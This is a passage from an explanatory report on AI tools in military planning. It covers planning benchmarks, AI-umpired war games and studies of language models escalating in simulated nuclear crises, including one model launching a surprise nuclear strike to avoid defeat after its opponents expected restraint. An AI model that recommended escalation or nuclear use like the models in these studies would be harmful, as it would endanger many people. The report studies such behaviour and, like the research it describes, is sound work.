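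Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco hope for staff reductions like the one in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where 20 people using Maven did targeting work that took 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. Two decades of other changes may have contributed to that reduction, and the tools they propose for ammunition and air missions do not yet exist. They expect the main obstacle to be data rather than software, because much of the data the tools would need is in slides and spreadsheets that units keep in their own formats.

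Even when AI can read all the documents, it may not draw the right conclusions from them. For *MA-Bench*, a test of mission analysis, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) had planning experts write ten fictional crises. Each came with ten to twelve documents that were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. The experts also wrote 1,257 requirements, such as a task the staff should identify or a mistake it should avoid. Twenty language models then wrote mission analyses.

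The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 per cent of the requirements. Across the main group of 16 models, the pass rate was 58 per cent for points stated in a single document, 49 per cent for points that required combining several facts, and 33 per cent for points the model had to infer. Models were better at describing a situation than at anticipating the decisions it would require. Giving them more time to reason made no consistent difference.

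About 60 per cent of the failures were omissions. In one crisis, a table named seven partner governments, but a mission analysis by Claude Opus 5 mentioned only "willing regional partners". The phrase is true, and an officer could easily overlook it, but nobody can plan flights from an airfield without knowing which country has agreed. The models also made mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. In the section on known facts, they made 44 per cent of the possible mistakes.

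The test has no human baseline, so it can't show whether the models did worse than human planners would have. A planning team needs a week or more to write such an analysis, and a hurried team would also leave things out. An AI model did the grading, and when four planners graded a sample, they often disagreed. Scale AI, the company behind the test, sells planning software to the military, although these results are unlikely to help sell it.

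The 62 per cent and 97 per cent figures measure different steps on different scales, but the gap between them fits Ohlund's explanation that the best DASH tool did well partly because people had prepared its data.

*MA-Bench* also encountered the problem that the Pentagon feared in its dispute with Anthropic. A content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's analyses mid-sentence, including all five for one crisis. *MA-Bench* counted these as refusals and graded the fragments. A military staff would notice that an analysis had been cut off, but would then have to finish the work another way.

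### War games with an AI umpire

The Army's Command and General Staff College used AI for the later step in which a staff plays out its plans. On 12 November 2025, two groups of 16 officers planned a campaign against a powerful enemy in the Indo-Pacific. They entered each unit's location and task, and a language model estimated the losses, the remaining fuel and what each side had learned. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026), by instructors and students from the college, reports that the groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand completed one or two.

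If the two groups split the nine turns between them, each completed four or five, which is a smaller improvement on two than nine would be. According to the article, the nine turns also became equivalent to 900 because the software ran hundreds of random variations within each one. Those variations show how luck might change a result, but officers learn less from them than they would from 900 turns in which both sides make new decisions.

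The software detected a fuel shortage at a base before the supply officers did. The officers also had to correct the software, for instance when it underestimated how many missiles the enemy could fire at once. Earlier versions had been too favourable to the American side.

The officers had 60 to 90 seconds to check each result, which was typically 800–1,200 words long. At 250 words a minute, one person would need three to five minutes just to read it. The officers could divide up the text or go straight to the tables, and they evidently caught some errors. But an officer who read only the section on fuel would not notice if it contradicted the section on losses.

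An AI umpire also determines how the enemy reacts, so the enemy is less likely to do something the software did not predict. Peck (2025) quotes two RAND researchers who warn that using AI to impersonate an opposing commander risks "a dangerous mirage of knowledge". A human opponent could study the software's patterns and exploit them. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the July 2026 DASH sprint included game theory, the study of choices that depend on what others choose. Henley does not say whether a human opponent adapted to the software's plans.

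### A flawed plan at the Army War College

Staff at the Army War College, which trains senior officers, used Scale AI's planning software, Donovan, in a week-long war game in May 2025. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report that Donovan guessed the answers to calculations such as how long a unit would take to move, reasoned poorly about maps, and forgot earlier work unless users kept reminding it.

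Because of this experience, organisers of a game on 18 July discouraged a team from using Donovan at the start. When they allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan for a plan. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the plan looked sound but required resources the team did not have. The players built on it for half an hour before they noticed the shortfall. Even then, one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

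Wilcox and Metcalf call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears. A confident colonel with a bad plan can also anchor a staff, but colleagues can ask the colonel where the fuel will come from, and a colonel who has done the planning should know. In this game, the player treated the software's approval as an answer to the objection, although the software had never accounted for the shortage. Discussion eventually corrected the plan, so the software only delayed dissent.

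In another exercise on 1 July, students had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. They chose a less aggressive policy than the software had first recommended. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, which the instructor considered a serious omission.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such software cannot make the leap of imagination needed to raise something its instructions leave out. One exercise is weak evidence for such a general claim. The instructor had noticed students leaving out Taiwan ever since it faded from the news, so the AI failed to correct an existing oversight but did not create it. The students might also have got a different answer if they had asked the AI what they had overlooked.

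Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal and report no matched team that played without AI. Donovan ran GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. Better models should make fewer mistakes about resources, but people might not be any quicker to question the mistakes that remain. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think a problem through before consulting the software, so that they have something to compare its answer with.

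### Broken links and deliberate deception

In the sprints, programmers often sat beside the people using their software and could fix problems quickly. The official accounts do not describe anyone cutting users off from the software halfway through a plan or replacing it with a weaker backup. NATO's simulations broke links between members of an organisation, but not between a staff and its planning software.

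A test could recreate the fictional brigade's outdated map by cutting off the data partway through. Evaluators could then count how many plans still worked when the connection returned, and check whether the battle managers could finish a plan the software had half built.

The conflicting documents in *MA-Bench* come closer to testing how a planner handles false information, but they label unconfirmed reports as unconfirmed, which an enemy would not do with its deceptions. War on the Rocks warns that decoy units and false signals could mislead a headquarters without anyone hacking its software. A planner could then produce a viable plan to attack decoy tanks, and the DASH measure would count it as a success if the aircraft had enough fuel to reach them.

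### Losing the habit of planning

Wilcox and Metcalf, like Rosen and Anderson-Samways, fear that officers who routinely hand work to software will lose judgement that takes a career to build. According to War on the Rocks, the risk is greater if a headquarters also cuts staff because the software is doing their work.

Writing a plan also teaches people about the situation. Wilcox and Pfaff quote General Dwight Eisenhower's remark that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". Officers who have worked out a route know which roads they rejected and why, so they can choose another when a bridge collapses, while someone who has only approved the route may have to start again.

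The college's instructors and students saw almost the opposite in their war game. They report that officers using AI exercised judgement more often than those working by hand, and found 40 per cent more risks and alternatives. Software that takes over the bookkeeping could give inexperienced officers more practice at thinking about an enemy's response. These officers might then become better at judging plans but worse at writing them. A single afternoon's exercise cannot show how either skill would change over several years.

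The Pentagon is already introducing such tools. In June 2026, it launched Agent Network, which, according to War on the Rocks, turns intelligence and operational data into options for commanders within seconds. DASH 1 offers a simple way to measure how using these tools affects people's skills. It began by recording how well battle managers worked without the new software. After they had used the software for a year, evaluators could give the same people a similar problem, again without it.

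## Language models as advisers in simulated crises

The Air Force's sprints scored plans on whether they could work, but did not test whether carrying them out would make a war bigger. To study that, researchers have put language models into invented international crises and recorded how far they escalate, or raise the level of threat or violence. In a set of games published in February 2026, at least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. In a larger test published that August, models recommended using them in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers built the tests.

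### How a simulated crisis works

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a game that others have since copied. One language model played the leaders of eight countries, each with its own history and aims. The game opened with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident, and ran for 14 simulated days. Each day, a program gave every country a description of the world and a list of 27 permitted actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The countries chose their actions, another model described the consequences, and the next day started from that description.

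Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear strike. A country would have to open peace talks 30 times to offset the score of one nuclear strike, so a few extreme choices can greatly raise an average.

The researchers ran the game with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base. Only GPT-4-Base had not been trained to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. All five models escalated early in the game, sometimes suddenly, and GPT-4-Base escalated most. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions still outnumbered escalatory ones and that nuclear strikes were rare.

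In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave national-security experts and language models the same two-move crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or just to give the team's decision.

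Developers have replaced all these models several times over, so the 2024 figures reveal little about the software that armed forces use now.

### Nuclear games between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games across seven scenarios, with 329 turns in total. In three games, a model played against a copy of itself.

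On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, declared an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the declaration. Both sides moved at once. Each could choose from 30 actions: eight kinds of concession, a return to the starting positions, and 21 steps from a diplomatic protest to the destruction of cities. Payne gave each action a value that the models could not see. All-out conventional war was worth 100, a limited nuclear strike 450, and strategic nuclear war 1,000. The side whose action had the higher value gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

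In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets rather than cities. A King's College London press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same percentage for nuclear threats, which makes the result sound milder than it was.

Strategic nuclear war broke out in three games, and Gemini chose it deliberately in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme move, which became strategic nuclear war under a rule that randomly escalated some nuclear moves. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises how Payne designed and interpreted this rule. Payne's totals include the two accidental wars, so they may also include some accidental tactical strikes.

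The models made more than 650 choices and never picked any of the eight concessions, though they sometimes reduced the violence and returned to their starting positions 45 times.

Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The other nine could run for up to 40 turns. The win–loss records in the table exclude games between copies of the same model.

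| Model | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, deadline | Average action value, no deadline | Average action value, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in all eight of its games with a deadline and in one of the six without. In one game, a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn. Its reasoning described the alternative to a nuclear strike as "certain strategic defeat", and it launched a limited strike and won. Its opponents predicted restraint based on its earlier behavior, several times just before GPT-5.2 struck.

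The deadline may not have caused all of this change, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, Payne told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive. In another, Payne told them that defeat would destroy the regime and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario. *The Prompt War* (2025) objects more broadly that long games between models produce patterns too complex for anyone to isolate simple causes. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would be a fairer test of the deadline's effect.

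The rules also made a nuclear strike on the last turn unusually tempting, because the player kept the territory and the game ended before the other side could reply. A government that launched a strike when an ultimatum expired would still face the other side's remaining missiles.

### Asking the same question five times

A military staff is more likely to ask a model for a recommendation than to let it run a crisis for 40 turns. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested this simpler use in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and at Scale AI, which makes Donovan.

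Experts wrote 76 crisis scenarios in which a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate, and 75 more about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, recommended one option from a short list. In the crises, the options were no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Each model answered every version of every question five times, with the options randomly reordered each time.

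No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its answers about crises. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

The models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent, with five matching answers 72 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek the least, at 25 per cent. The order of the options had only a small effect. The multiple-choice format does not explain the inconsistency either. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) found that five older models also gave substantially different advice from run to run when they answered in their own words.

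If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of runs, an officer who asks once will probably not see that advice. An officer who does see it may take it for the model's settled view. If five officers each ask once, the chance that at least one of them receives it is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵), and they could discover that the model's advice varies by comparing their answers.

Consistency is no guarantee of good advice either. Gemini was the steadiest model in the crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

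### What a few words can change

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They added an instruction of fewer than 50 words that asked each country to think privately about ways to de-escalate before acting. The average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, and nuclear actions fell from about six in ten games to none. Reducing the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, lowered the score by up to 48 per cent.

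The paper concludes that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But its experiments tested only one model, and they measured escalation without measuring whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave way on everything would have scored very well.

If a short instruction can make a model less aggressive, another can presumably make it more aggressive, perhaps without anyone intending it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a fictional contest. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so launching always won. The instructions did not mention civilians and said that the country's leaders expected to win.

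In one version, the country was already winning easily and had no need to launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40 per cent of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to do all the reasoning in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent. When the instruction was to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 per cent. An officer could easily add such an instruction so that colleagues could read the reasoning, without expecting it to affect the advice.

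Some changes in wording are better reasons for the advice to change. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to their crisis scenarios saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. The share of recommendations that were nuclear rose by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models. Changing the country being advised had a larger effect. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of recommendations to North Korea and 10 per cent of those to the United States. Some of this difference may be appropriate, since countries have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes took them into account, for example by citing China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

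### The model or the game

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and the results could hardly be further apart.

| Test | Role of GPT-5.2 | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leader, up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Leader, up to 12–20 turns | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser, one question | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Adviser, one move in a game | 93–100% of answers |

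A long game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon, so a percentage of games can't be compared directly with a percentage of answers. But the last two rows both give percentages of single answers, and those still differ about fiftyfold.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that the aims set by the game cause much of the escalation. The researchers, who work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had models play two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The models wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. When the models also set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Telling that side to settle the dispute on its own terms led to nuclear use. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which feature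 of their design mattered.

Payne's rules for the February games encouraged escalation. They gave territory to the more aggressive side and heavily discounted threats against cities until either side had used a nuclear weapon, so using one made later threats more effective. The models could not see the underlying formula, but they saw the results of earlier turns.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) puts more weight on the models' training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy mostly covers threats and resolve, with less on how to accept a defeat or end a war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep many of their doubts private.

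The game cannot be the whole explanation, because different models behave differently under the same rules. When given Touchent's English prompt for the country that was already winning, Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended a launch and GPT-5.2 always did. A model's training seems to affect how readily it escalates, but the task and its wording can also move the same model most of the way from one extreme to the other. A model's escalation rate therefore means little without a description of the test.

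### From the games to a real crisis

The argument for concern is that AI advice will make real crises more likely to escalate, because language models escalate in simulations, armed forces are giving these models to their staffs, and leaders rely on their staffs.

In the games run by Rivera and colleagues and by Payne, the models were the leaders, and no person could overrule them. Most nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Touchent's results show that making the model an adviser does not by itself make it cautious.

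A common objection is that nothing is at stake in a game. Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that models lack it. This is a reason to doubt that games predict what human leaders would do, which is also Panda and Reddie's main complaint. It matters much less for predicting a model's advice, because a model advising a real president would have no fear either. A better reason to doubt those predictions is that models may respond differently when a problem is presented as a game. Touchent used a game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes.

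Making models choose from a list of actions can also distort the results. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "none of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 19 per cent of their answers about crises, and often combined listed options or attached conditions to them. On arms control, where the original list offered only cooperation or refusal, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

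None of these experiments gave a model's recommendation to a person who then had to choose, so the evidence is weakest on how advice affects decisions. Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiments showed that people accept wrong answers to puzzles, but a puzzle has a correct answer. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) asked 450 people how they would divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with one of 150 other participants and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither changed how they divided the money.

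Together, the two experiments suggest that people may defer to a model more on questions of fact than on what they value, though a decision about charity is very different from one in a nuclear crisis. A president might ignore a model's advice to threaten a nuclear strike but accept its forecast that the enemy will back down, which could lead the president to make the threat anyway.

People can also be cautious about handing over control. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a journalist's account of a war game at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, describes groups playing senior Chinese officials who could let an AI system run their ships' defences. Every group required human approval before the system fired, and kept that rule no matter how dangerous the crisis became. People may be less wary of software that only gives advice than of software that controls weapons.

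### Missing options and matching errors

An adviser can influence a decision by choosing which options a leader sees. A leader may reject every nuclear option on a list and still never learn that a small concession could have ended the crisis. The models in Payne's games never made concessions, and for advisers this may matter more than how often they chose nuclear strikes. Jensen and colleagues worry that software could make nuclear threats seem normal by suggesting them often. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach is more troubled by the effect on people than by the models' own tendencies, because decision aids can make their users complacent.

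Human advisers also leave things out, as the students at the Army War College did with Taiwan. A model can produce a longer list than a tired staff, and the arms-control answers show it can propose compromises when the format allows. A staff could easily ask the model for options in its own words, including at least one concession.

Opposing governments that consult the same model face a further risk, because both copies might advise that a show of force will make the other side back down. Each leader would then threaten the other, expecting a retreat, and read the other's threat as aggression.

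Payne's three games between copies of the same model give mixed evidence. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear level by the fourth turn and finished in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns, and neither went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Using the same model on both sides can therefore keep a crisis quiet if the model is cautious, or speed it up if the model is aggressive. With one game per model, each in a different scenario, we can't tell which is more likely.

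Two copies of a model will not always give the same advice, since a model often answers the same question differently, but they share a tendency that would show up over many decisions. Using different models would help somewhat. Jensen and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of their eight models and found significant differences in crisis advice for 27. But all eight recommended against a state seeking its own nuclear weapons at least 99 per cent of the time, so models from different companies can also share a tendency.

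A staff cannot detect such a tendency by asking its model again. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak repeatedly while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale. They propose checking models against historical crises, human players and games whose best strategy can be calculated. A model tested on a historical crisis, however, may repeat what it has read instead of working out an answer. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic war games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

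## Rules for what people and machines may do when contact is lost

A leader who has taken good advice still has to get an order through. When orders stop arriving, what units and weapons do next depends on rules set beforehand. Those rules may require them to wait for contact, withdraw or continue the last task, or may allow them to choose a new action without orders.

Any of these rules can go wrong. Suppose the invented brigade has ordered a company to cross the bridge at 02:00 and attack a fuel depot, and the company's radio goes dead at midnight. If the company waits, a neighbouring company may attack the depot alone. If it withdraws, it may leave a gap in the line when the only problem was a flat radio battery. If it attacks on schedule, it may hit friendly troops who captured the depot an hour earlier. If its commander picks a better target, the company may move into the brigade's own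 artillery fire.

In *Some Fundamental Concepts of C2 in Contested Environments*, U.S. Air Force officer Lyle distinguishes the authority to act from the ability to control what happens. An infantry company usually carries its own supplies and can see much of what matters to its task. But a strike by stealth aircraft may depend on tankers, electronic warfare and planners in several places, so a squadron with full authority might still not be able to carry it out safely. Lyle therefore opposes a blanket rule that units should press on to keep the initiative, since pausing is sometimes better.

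### Mission command, letters of last resort and Perimeter

Under mission command, the officer on the spot decides what to do, guided by the superior's purpose. The officer's mistakes are usually local, and a new order can correct some of them once contact returns. Nuclear forces have also had to decide what people may do when contact is lost, but with far less chance to correct mistakes.

Britain keeps at least one submarine with nuclear missiles on patrol at all times. Each new prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each of the four such submarines, and each crew locks its letter in a safe. A commander would open the letter only after concluding that an attack had destroyed the British government. One of the commander's checks is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The contents are secret, but the historian Peter Hennessy has described the likely options: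 retaliate, hold fire, use your own judgement, or put the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system entered service in 1985. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), based on accounts from people who worked on Soviet weapons. Soviet leaders would activate the system in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. The designers had also considered a fully automatic version, but the Soviet Union did not build it. It is still unclear how much freedom the duty officers had to refuse.

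| Arrangement | Who decides | When | On what evidence | How to withdraw the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission command | The commander on the spot | During the operation | What the unit can see and hear | Send a new order once contact returns |
| Letters of last resort | The prime minister, or the submarine's commander if the letter says so | On taking office | Signs that the British government is gone | Replace the letter before anyone acts on it |
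| Perimeter | Leaders activate it, then duty officers decide | In a crisis, then after an attack | Nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership | Switch the system off before contact fails |

Nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch, so the last two arrangements depend heavily on the evidence. Silence alone is poor evidence. *To the Point of Failure* (Walker and Wehsener, 2022) reports that a communications failure in 1961 cut Strategic Air Command off from three missile-warning systems and left its officers wondering whether an attack had begun. The helicopter pilots on their way to Desert One in 1980 assumed that silence meant all was well. Perimeter's designers required signs of explosions as well as silence, which made a broken cable much less likely to start a war.

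Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, argued that the system made false alarms less dangerous. Leaders who feared an attack could activate it and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died, instead of launching on a radar warning alone. The British letters can have the same effect, because a hidden submarine does not have to fire before enemy missiles land. But Perimeter could deter only an enemy who knew about it, and the Soviet Union kept it secret.

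The United States has also pre-delegated authority to use nuclear weapons. Declassified documents show that President Eisenhower approved instructions in the 1950s that let certain senior commanders use these weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach the president. By contrast, no official had delegated the authority to shoot down an airliner before 11 September 2001.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires of weapons

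A weapon that can choose targets also needs instructions for losing contact. The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A drone that an operator sends against a particular formation of tanks is semi-autonomous. If the drone may attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because the directive does not treat a type of tank as a specific group.

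The 2012 version of the directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be unable to select and engage new targets by themselves if communications degraded or failed. The Department of Defense left that requirement out of the 2023 version, which removed a direct instruction to engineers about what to build. The change may still matter less than it seems, because a weapon that started choosing its own targets whenever its link failed would meet the definition of an autonomous system and would normally need a special review.

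The nearest rule in the 2023 text covers all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must either get further input from the operator, which jamming would prevent, or end the attack.

Suppose an operator gives a drone 30 minutes to attack military trucks in a square five kilometres wide, and jamming cuts the link after ten. The directive does not automatically require the drone to stop, so it can keep searching for another 20 minutes before it must end the attack. If the brigade learns at minute 15 that a convoy of buses has entered the square, it cannot call off the attack. The rule confines an outdated order to the time and area the operator set, so it prevents more harm when those limits are tight.

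The directive mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. It does not require a person to approve each shot. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the phrase "in the loop" wrongly implies continuous oversight, which many conventional weapons do not have either, and that the important judgment comes before anyone deploys the weapon. It also points out that the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never been clearly defined, which weakens the requirement.

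Most autonomous weapons must pass two reviews by senior Pentagon officials, one before formal development and another before fielding. The reviewers check, among other things, that people can understand the controls and switch the system's functions on and off. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

Some defensive systems are exempt from these reviews, including those that protect bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. To be exempt, these systems must have an operator supervising them and must target "materiel", meaning equipment, rather than people. Patriot and Aegis do this kind of work. The restriction to equipment offers little protection to an aircrew, because an aircraft is equipment even with people inside, as there were in the Tornado in 2003.

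The directive covers only weapons, so it does not apply to software that only advises. A program that chooses a target and fires needs approval from top Pentagon officials, but one that puts a school on a list of recommended targets does not, as long as a person gives the order. The Pentagon has other guidance for such software, including six principles for responsible AI, but it issued those in a 2021 memo, which has less force than a department instruction. KJZZ reported that four of ten officials surveyed by government auditors said their projects' requirements were not aligned with those principles.

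### Which version applies in December 2026

The directive's 25 January 2023 version appears to be still in force. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. No new version seems to have become public by early December. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive issues, so newer rules may exist that outsiders cannot see.

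Trump's memorandum defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", which leaves no place for software. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action as needed. A jammed drone does not easily fit that definition because its operators may be unable to do either. The update could settle whether setting limits before launch is enough to meet the requirement.

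The January 2026 AI Acceleration Strategy did not replace the directive either. It said the Pentagon would become an "AI-first" fighting force. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Hegseth also ordered the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang took the order to imply that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints. The immediate change was to contracts, and it led to the dispute with Anthropic.

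Changes to military doctrine could affect how staffs work more directly. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon revised its targeting manual in April without publishing it. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing present practice and the chapter describes a possible future. The change would matter most under jamming, when a system that needs only monitoring could keep operating with no one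 monitoring it.

On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply drones and robots for all the armed forces. The published plans concern money, purchasing and careers, and do not mention new rules for drones that lose contact. The command is not yet operating. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners have until 7 January to propose a commander and until October 2027 to reach an initial capability. Vincent says creating the command requires a law, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create it under existing law, and that the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

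### What governments have promised

According to the White House, President Biden and President Xi affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only that decision, so either country could still use AI to interpret warnings or recommend a response. It also includes no way to check compliance.

The record of Trump's talks with Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 is even thinner. Trump said the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. China's account said that AI should remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of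 military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements that followed the talks. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but a future government could not hold China to it, and an officer could not tell from it whether "involved" means approving each strike or writing the drone's instructions a day earlier.

American law on AI and nuclear weapons may become more specific. Congress declared in December 2024 that AI should not weaken the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft does not include a ban on AI choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

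The committee's draft would also write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses. Liang does not say how these requirements would apply to a weapon that is out of radio range. They would rule out many uses of autonomy under jamming if they require supervision throughout an attack, but would change much less if they require only that the controls exist. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and both texts were still drafts when Liang described them.

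The United Nations General Assembly has voted by large majorities for action on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 states supported a resolution on them and three opposed it, including Russia. In November 2025, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a similar text by 156 votes to 5, and this time the United States also voted against. The committee also approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with the United States and Russia voting against. None of these resolutions is binding.

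A treaty would bind the states that joined it. At a conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, states were to consider an expert group's elements for an agreement under the Convention on Conventional Weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States instead proposed five years of work on a non-binding text, according to a Bulgarian summary of a *Newsweek* report. The United States argued that existing law already covers these weapons, that governments can update non-binding rules faster, and that autonomous functions can reduce harm to civilians. The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a mandate that most states want.

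### Crisis lines between states

Governments that cannot agree on rules can still talk when something goes wrong, if the crisis line between them works. Walker and Wehsener sort the failures of these lines by cause, and their examples show that better equipment would fix only some of them.

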